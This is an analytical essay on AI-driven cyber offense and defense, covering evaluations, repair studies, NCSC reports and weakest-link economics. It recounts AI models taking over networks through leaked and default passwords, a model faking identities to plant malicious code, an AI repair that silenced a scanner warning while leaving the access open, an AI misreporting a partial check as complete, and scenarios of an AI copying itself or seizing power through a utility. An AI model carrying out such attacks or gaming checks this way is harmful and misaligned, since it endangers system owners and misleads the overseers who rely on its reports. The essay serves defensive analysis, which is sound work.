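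If an AI wrongly reports that a weakness doesn't exist, the system's owner is unlikely to look for it again. Claude Code made this kind of mistake when asked which roles could read the storage folders. It said that no folder had its own access policy, but it had looked at only 40 of roughly 5,000 folders. Sixty-five had policies that gave everyone read access, though other settings may have blocked some of that access. A random sample of 40 would miss all 65 about 59% of the time. Claude Code did mention the sample size, but in a note below the answer.

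Sola has an obvious interest in this result, and the coding agents spent less than three minutes on the average question. They might have done much better with more time or better instructions. But Sola's product led on 24 of the 28 questions while running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper and weaker model than the two agents used. A complete inventory seems to have made up for the less capable model, which is encouraging for near-peer defenders.

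At standard prices, running the searches for all 28 questions cost about $16 with Claude Code and $31 with Codex, so even a small company could afford to repeat them every week.

### From a finding to a repair

Somebody still has to fix what the AI finds. A specialist quoted in Computer Weekly asks whether companies act on the results of large scans or let them "disappear into the abyss". Project Glasswing's backlog of code flaws suggests the worry is reasonable.

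Repairs can be quick when the owner controls everything involved. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a check of nine machines that a healthcare company used for its AI agents. The check found four serious problems, including a file with 12 credentials and settings files that every user of the machine could read. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day, but they also saved backups of the files, which presumably still contained the credentials.

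A defender can't repair a system without knowing that it exists. An AI that reads the retailer's main cloud account won't find a server that the marketing department rented elsewhere on a credit card. Microsoft's old test tenant and the servers missing from a company's Terraform files are similar cases.

Even for a known system, the AI needs to know what each setting is for. *JAF* (2026), which uses AI agents to sort cloud misconfigurations, explains that distinguishing a setting the software needs from a mistake requires knowing both the software and its surroundings. Suppose the retailer's sales report has permission to delete order records but hasn't used it for eleven months. An AI removes the permission, and in January the yearly clean-up of old orders fails. The AI could not have learned from the account's recent activity that the clean-up needed that permission.

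David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks this is why attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes his argument, in which he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can shut down the business as completely as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

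This is probably too pessimistic about the simplest repairs. After closing a public folder, an AI can check from outside that strangers can no longer open it, and an administrator can reverse the change in seconds if something breaks. Deleting a forgotten server is riskier. The NCSC itself advises judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon nonetheless says that organizations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them. The NCSC is developing a system called Cyber Shield, which should eventually find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

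AI repairs can also fail without anyone noticing. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three models on repairing Terraform files in which the code scanner Checkov had found a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the warning in 83% of its 96 repairs. The researchers closely examined 14 of its repairs to real-world files and judged that ten had left the weakness in place. In one type of case, the model rearranged a rule that gave access to every resource in the account. Checkov no longer flagged the rule, but the access was as broad as before.

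The other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had similar failure rates. All three are old, and each got one attempt with a short prompt, so current models would probably do better. Newer systems also work in several steps. *SHIELDS* (2026) uses AI agents that change an operating system's settings, scan it again and retry if the problem remains, with a safety review included. But scanning again with the same checker wouldn't catch a rule that only looks repaired. Trying the forbidden action, such as reading a folder that the account should no longer be able to open, would be more reliable.

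AI can also help administrators make these changes themselves. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that suggests login rules, such as which employees need a second proof of identity. The study gave about half of its 162 freelance administrators access to the agent's suggestions. This group scored 48% higher than the others over four tasks and took 43% less time to reach the same accuracy.

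The administrators had the most trouble spotting missing standard protections. Scores on this task run from 0 to 1 and fall when someone overlooks a gap or reports a false one. An administrator who found half of the gaps, and was right about half of those reported, would score 0.5. The administrators averaged 0.15 without the agent and 0.46 with it. Microsoft sells the agent and ran the trial in a simulated company, so the gains in a real one may be smaller.

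A careful repair can be slow. In one of the tasks, the administrators had to plan a rule that blocks old, insecure login methods. Good practice is to try the rule on a very small, low-risk group, then on larger ones, and to include everyone only in the fifth phase. The delay gives staff time to find devices, such as warehouse printers, that still log in the old way, but it also leaves the old methods open for most employees until the last phases.

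If the weakness is at a supplier, the retailer can restrict the supplier's access but can't change the supplier's settings. The university test had the same limit, since the testers weren't allowed to touch the systems of vendors or cloud providers.

### Strangers' systems

Defenders also can't legally repair other people's computers without permission. American and British law make it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, and good intentions alone don't make it legal. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers, which lowers the risk but doesn't change the statute. The professionals and AI agents at the university could work only because its disclosure policy protected them. They had to stay within a list of approved networks and weren't allowed to try to deceive anyone.

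The researchers who found thousands of open medical imaging servers only warned the people responsible for them, whereas a criminal could have requested patient records immediately. A well-meaning AI that closed the servers itself would have been breaking in, and might also have cut a hospital off from its X-rays.

Governments can sometimes get permission. In 2021 a US court let the FBI remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft email servers whose owners hadn't removed them. The FBI didn't patch the flaws that had let the hackers in, so the owners still had to do that.

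Large providers are in a better legal position to find and close these weaknesses because the systems run on their equipment and under their terms. Amazon promised after the Capital One theft to look for customers' misconfigured firewalls, and Google blocked exposed keys from accessing Gemini. Buterin's defensive AIs could do much of their work through such companies. They would have more trouble with a machine on a clinic's own premises if its owner doesn't answer email.

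### Remedies that remove whole classes

Defenders can avoid much of this work by changing how systems log people in and grant access, so that a whole class of weakness disappears.

| Remedy | What it takes away from an intruder | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and security keys | Guessed, leaked and phished passwords | Getting an employee to approve a program, or a help desk to reset a login |
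| Credentials that expire within hours | Old keys from public code or stolen files | Taking over a machine that can request new ones |
| Secure default settings | Openings that nobody chose | Older systems, and settings that people loosen for convenience |
| Minimal permissions | Many of the paths from one account to another | Accounts whose job requires broad access |

The best evidence is for logins. In 2019 Google reported that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attempts to take over accounts, and that prompts on the user's phone stopped 90%. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study. The study predates AI callers, but being more persuasive doesn't help a caller get past a security key. Adoption is harder. In Verizon's data, most suppliers whose cloud accounts lacked even ordinary multi-factor authentication hadn't fixed all of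 those accounts.

Short-lived credentials would make most of the keys on GitHub worthless. Instead of storing a permanent key, a program proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives a credential that expires after, say, an hour, so a copy found a year later is useless. But permanent keys evidently remain common, since most of the working secrets that GitGuardian retested years later were still valid. Expiry also does little against a fast intruder. Paige Thompson, for example, took temporary credentials from Capital One's server.

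Only one company has to decide to make a default secure. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage folders unless the customer turns the block off. The change didn't affect existing folders, so audits like the one by Goldberg and colleagues remain useful.

Minimal permissions are the least uniform of these remedies, because each program needs its own set. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared what 789 cloud applications were allowed to do with what they needed. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of them, and 18.8% had permissions they didn't need that could have been used to gain still more power. Another survey, cited by Alsaid and colleagues, found overly broad administrator rights in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it examined. The two surveys measured different things, but both found that excessive permissions were common in real projects.

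AI is well suited to comparing the permissions granted with the permissions needed. The work is tedious, most of the information is inside the company, and a mistake usually causes an error message that somebody can act on. The AI could still do harm by removing a permission that is needed but rarely used, as with the retailer's yearly clean-up, so it should ask before removing one.

### What the NCSC has seen

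In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (B, T and Chismon, 2026), published on November 24, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks with AI agents in Britain since September. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency added that none of the weaknesses were new, but that AI had made them faster to find. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes.

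The attackers mostly used ready-made agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The most prominent program was Artex, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. Developers originally built such software to test defenses, so the retailer could run the same kind of program against its own network and look for the forgotten key before attackers do.

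This judgment supports the optimistic case, with some reservations. "Good practice" includes installing patches, so the NCSC isn't saying that nearly all the attacks worked without exploiting code flaws. It also has no figures on how many organizations followed its advice and stayed safe. The agent programs were noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Organizations with poor security are also the most likely victims of low-effort, automated attacks, so these cases provide little evidence of how a much stronger AI would do against a careful defender.

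The agency's advice was not new either. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne blames weaknesses that organizations have "tolerated for far too long". Organizations had years to fix these weaknesses while attackers were slower. AI tools make the work cheaper and the recent attacks give owners a stronger reason to do it, but the NCSC already sounded more urgent in December. Its next post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that AI's progress has changed the risks for every organization.

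## Does a stronger AI gain an advantage outside code?

A superintelligent AI and a teenager who find the same access key left on GitHub get the same access. Many footholds need no superior ability, so a near-peer AI defender can't close them off by being good at finding code flaws. A separate claim is that a stronger AI also makes better use of these routes, because it can combine small permissions, deceive people or work faster.

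If easy footholds are the only problem, near-peer AIs can solve most of it by checking accounts and settings thoroughly, since the stronger AI has no particular advantage in trying default passwords. But if the stronger AI also makes better use of what it finds, near-peer AIs may miss paths that it would notice, or respond too slowly.

### Footholds that need little skill

Models from early 2025 could already take over accounts in a badly defended network. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, from inside a training network full of deliberate weaknesses. In each of six two-hour runs, the models took over at least one account, even though more than a third of their commands were faulty. The average cost was about $17 per account. One account's settings let anyone request data encrypted with the user's password, and the models worked out the password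 from a list of common ones.

Those models started inside the network, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that started outside. It took place in a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attack and defense, which imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. Claude Opus 4.6 received only the network's public-facing addresses. In just over four hours, it took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, without exploiting any software flaw.

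It found a firewall's password in a configuration file and used that firewall to reach a second one. It then logged in to two security-monitoring programs that still had their factory passwords. One of these programs could run commands on the machines it monitored. Finally, it copied the passwords of all 22 user accounts, which the network stored in recoverable form. Fixing every code flaw in the network's programs would not have prevented any of these steps.

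The designers planted those weaknesses, but the attacker who got into more than 600 real firewalls in early 2026 relied on similar ones. The attacks do take some skill. On other test networks, a small model called alias2-mini captured no targets in eight scenarios and one of 27 in a ninth. But any recent leading model can easily gain the simpler footholds, so every near-peer and many criminals can too.

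### Where greater ability helps

Schneier on Security predicts that attackers who run out of code flaws will turn to users, credentials and loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers never anticipated. One such loophole at the furniture retailer lets an attacker start with Dana's right to reset warehouse passwords and end up controlling the whole network. Finding that path takes more thought than trying a leaked key.

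Stronger models are better at long attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), these include exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs. The institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

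Small differences in skill compound over a chain this long. An AI that gets one try at each step and succeeds 98% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 52% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would complete them in 19%. Real attackers can usually retry a failed step, which narrows the gap.

The difference between recent models is large too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of multi-step attack scenarios, against 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But tests like these usually mix code flaws with passwords and settings, so they can't show how much of the advantage lies outside code. GPT-6 Astra also led in Irregular's tests of finding new flaws in real software and hardware, where it solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

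There is less evidence about deception, since the persuasion experiments used models from early 2025 or before. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model creating fake identities and submitting malicious code to simulated open-source projects. The 29.2% is the share of simulations in which the model attacked, so it doesn't show how often the model would have fooled a real maintainer.

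The likely size of a stronger AI's lead is easier to estimate. The institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can finish with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, an AI with the six-month lead that worries Kokotajlo could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Newer models have beaten that trend, so the difference may now be larger.

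The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in the institute's tests, down from six to ten. Defenders might not be much further behind than that even if the leading companies refused to help them, because they could use the downloadable models, though criminals could too.

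### The odds of finding one opening

An intruder who can try many routes needs only one of them to work. Suppose opening number $i$ lets the intruder in with probability $p_i$ over the course of a year. If the openings are independent, the intruder fails only when every one of them holds, so

$$P(\text{foothold}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

Suppose the furniture retailer runs 20 software components, each with a 1% chance of letting the intruder in through a code flaw. It also has 1,000 accounts for employees, suppliers, programs and AI agents, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised, which is a tenth of the risk for a component. The chance that every component keeps the intruder out is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, and the chance that every account does is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. The chance that all of them keep the intruder out is about 30%, so the intruder has about a 70% chance of getting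 in.

The table shows what different repairs would achieve. The last column is for an AI that is ten times better at exploiting software, with a 10% chance of success for each component, but no better at breaking into accounts.

| Repair | Chance of a foothold | Against an AI ten times better at exploiting code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 96% |
| Perfect code | 63% | 63% |
| Account risk cut a hundredfold | 19% | 88% |
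| Both | 1% | 1% |

Perfect code hardly helps against the first intruder. On average, 0.2 components and one account will let that intruder in, so the accounts contribute five times as much risk even though each account is safer than each component. Passkeys combined with short-lived credentials might make every account close to a hundred times safer against some kinds of attack.

The numbers are invented, and the last column shows how much the results depend on them. If the retailer repairs only its accounts, an AI that is very good at finding code flaws still has an 88% chance of gaining a foothold, so the retailer needs to repair both its accounts and its code. Removing every code flaw would help less against an AI whose extra skill was in breaking into accounts. If that AI were twice as likely to break into each account, it would still have an 86% chance of gaining a foothold.

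### When weaknesses are shared

The formula treats the risk to each account as independent, but real accounts tend to fail together. All 1,000 may depend on the same login service, help desk and password rule.

In an extreme case, the only danger is a fault in the login service that has a 0.1% chance of occurring and would open all 1,000 accounts to an intruder at once. Each account still has a 0.1% risk, and the average number of open accounts is still one, but the chance that at least one account is open falls from 63% to 0.1%.

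In a less extreme and more realistic case, half of all companies like the retailer would enforce strong logins for everybody, giving each account a risk of only 0.001%, while the other half would not, leaving each account with a risk of about 0.2%. The average risk would still be 0.1%. An intruder would have a 1% chance of finding an open account at a careful company and an 86% chance at a careless one, which averages about 44%. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger to a typical company and understates it for a careless one.

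Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments show how weaknesses shared by many machines help an attacker. One of their simulated networks had ten web servers with the same code flaw and ten employees' computers with the same default password. Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker, captured 20 of 30 targets when there was no defense. When an AI defender protected a single web server, the attacker used the other nine and still captured 18. Protecting a single employee's computer achieved nothing. In another network, the attacker cracked one administrator password and used it to get into six machines it had been unable to enter.

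A shared weakness can also help defenders, because one repair may protect everything that depends on it. If a single rule requires a passkey for all 1,000 accounts, the retailer doesn't have to persuade each person separately. But an intruder can still look for an exception that somebody forgot.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied how individual efforts combine into a shared defense. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives to adding these efforts up. The smallest effort decides the result under the weakest-link rule, while the largest decides it under the best-shot rule, as when many people try for one prize and the community needs only one of them to succeed.

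Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems. If two people make efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the system's reliability depends on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ in the weakest-link case and on $\max(x_1, x_2)$ in the best-shot case. Each person weighs the value of a working system against the effort they put in.

Suppose the retailer values security enough to aim for level 8 on some scale, while a supplier with access to its network would stop at level 3. Under the best-shot rule, the retailer does all the work and both get level 8. Under the weakest-link rule, both end up at level 3, because extra effort by the retailer would cost money without making the shared system safer.

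Finding flaws in widely used software is close to a best-shot problem. If one near-peer AI finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, nobody else needs to find it, even if many weaker AIs missed it. Buterin's argument works best here. But each company still has to install the fix itself. Securing accounts and settings is closer to a weakest-link problem, where one excellent defender can't make up for a careless one.

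Varian also considers what happens as more people become involved, when some find it harder than others to protect the system. If their efforts add up, the system becomes more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can protect it easily. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard to be careful. Giving every employee an AI agent with its own account probably moves a company toward the second outcome.

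In theory, people are less tempted to leave the work to others when protection depends on the weakest link, because anyone who slacks off lowers their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found strong support for the theory. But the theory assumes that people know how their effort affects the whole and care about the result. A temporary worker in the retailer's warehouse may not know that reusing a password matters.

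Near-peer AIs could help here without being exceptionally capable. In Varian's weakest-link model, a system's reliability depends on the person or company with the least benefit relative to the cost of their effort, so an AI that makes basic security almost free for them makes the whole system more reliable. Giving the retailer's best administrator a more capable AI would make no difference.

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues against comparing a system's security to a chain, because well-designed systems are over-engineered, like planes, so that one failure doesn't bring them down. This is right about an attacker taking control of a system, but less so about gaining a foothold. A company with good internal barriers can survive the loss of one account, though the intruder has still got in.

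### Any company, or one in particular

How much these odds matter depends on what the intruder wants. An AI that needs money, processing power or somewhere to run a copy of itself can use almost any company. If it tries 1,000 well-defended companies and has an independent 1% chance at each, it is almost certain to get into at least one. Strong average defenses won't keep this intruder out, because every company would have to stop it.

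An intruder who needs the control system of one particular water utility has only the 1% chance, because it can't switch to an easier target as the attacker with the 600 firewalls did. Extra skill therefore matters more to this intruder. Doubling its chance of success would raise the utility's risk from 1% to 2%, whereas an attacker trying all 1,000 companies would gain little because it was already almost certain to get into at least one.

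Buterin is mainly concerned with this second kind of target, since he asks whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive. Stealing passwords from a thousand furniture retailers would not disprove his argument, but the passwords may help an attacker break into a utility if one of the retailers' suppliers also maintains the utility's computers.

A simple contest in Varian's paper helps explain when an attacker gives up. The defender has a cost $c$ per unit of effort and gains $v$ if the system holds. The attacker has a cost $d$ per unit of effort and gains $w$ if the system fails. The outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If $c/v$ is smaller than $d/w$, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If $c/v$ is larger, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking.

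Ordinary criminals have many possible victims, so they gain little by insisting on a well-protected one. An AI that needed one particular utility to seize power wouldn't give up easily, because it would gain enormously from success and might be able to run more copies of itself cheaply. Society would also lose a great deal if the attack succeeded, so defenders could justify spending much more than they do now. The utility's own managers may not agree, because they would bear only part of the loss.

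### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) is the best evidence that a lead in ability can matter against a well-defended network. Zero Energy is a range that imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

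| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute said both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed ideas about how the network might fail, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

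The conditions favored the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no people or AI agents were watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began much like intruders who already had a foothold in the network.

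Other conditions made the task harder, or at least different from a real attack. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't search for leaked passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud accounts or real users to deceive. The Astra models succeeded even though the institute had removed many of the routes that intruders use most.

Code flaws probably mattered here, since original security research usually means finding new ways to make software misbehave. The institute puts more emphasis on the attack as a whole. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets when given only a goal. The institute considers Zero Energy good evidence for the second criterion. Such a strategy could combine code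 flaws with settings and permissions.

The gap in ability is clearer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Sol is about four months behind Astra, and its attacks on the network never succeeded. A defender who had tested the network with Sol would have been wrongly reassured. This supports Kokotajlo's fear that even a short lead could be decisive, and it counts against the premise that AIs slightly behind the leader find most of what the leader finds.

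The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. The test also had Sol act as the attacker. A defensive AI could read every setting and permission, and perhaps the source code, so it wouldn't have to discover the network from the outside. Nobody has yet reported whether Sol could have found and closed the Astra models' routes with that access.

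The result also limits what can be concluded about code from the probability model. An AI that can do original research is more like the intruder in the table's last column, against whom perfect code makes a big difference. When defenders have already dealt with weak passwords and careless settings, as they largely had in Zero Energy, the remaining risk may well be in the code. In the next version, the institute plans to test breaking in from outside separately from moving around inside, which should show where the stronger models have their advantage.

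### From a foothold to control

Before controlling anything important, an intruder with one foothold usually has to avoid detection, cross into other parts of the network and keep its access long enough to use it. Its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose the intruder has a 70% chance of gaining a foothold at the retailer, a one-in-three chance of then going unnoticed and a one-in-five chance of then reaching the systems that matter. Its overall chance is about 5%. A stronger AI that was twice as likely to succeed at each of the two later steps would have an overall chance of about 19%, even if it was no better at getting in.

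Detection can stop intruders even after they have stolen a great deal. Focused Hunts' *Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day Chain Enables Unauthenticated Root Access* (October 2026) described a group that combined two code flaws to break into a company's VPN device, probably using AI to help write the attack code. The intruders collected passwords and the keys to encrypted drives, but researchers caught them before they could use any of it.

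Separating networks can protect systems even when nobody notices the attack. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' network of 30 targets, ten were databases in a separate section reachable through only one connection. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled all the web servers and employees' computers but never found that connection, so it captured none of the databases. Each run lasted only an hour, and a more capable or more patient attacker might have found the connection.

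The same researchers also tested AI defenders that were active during the attack. In a simulation of a hospital group and a government agency, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it from every relevant machine 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block but never took over a machine. Without a defender, an earlier attack on the same network had succeeded after about 48 hours over several sessions.

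In the attack on the technology company, the defender changed the passwords of all user accounts, which is one way to revoke access. This slowed the attack, which took 12 hours instead of four and reached six machines instead of 11. Schneier's essay warns that attackers will go after defensive AIs and their networks, and here the attacker was still able to exploit the defender's own records. The defender had forgotten to change the factory passwords on the monitoring programs, so the attacker logged in to one of them and found a new administrator password in a record of the defender's commands.

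The small model alias2-mini performed very poorly as an attacker, but in two simulated networks it defended as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Each model stopped the attacker completely when it could change settings on every machine. In the larger network, however, both did so with firewall rules that made every server unreachable, which would have shut down a real company's business.

In the technology company's network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker about six times sooner than Claude Opus 4.6, but it never changed the passwords. After four hours, it locked itself out by disabling password logins on its own machine before setting up a key. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers had written the instructions for Claude and didn't adapt them for the smaller model, so better instructions might have helped.

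These experiments ran most setups only once. The defenders of the technology company, hospital group and government agency had a 30-minute head start. Attacker and defender were also equally capable when Claude played both sides. The experiments therefore don't show whether a near-peer could contain an AI that was months ahead of it. Zero Energy doesn't show this either, because the Astra models had nobody to hide from.
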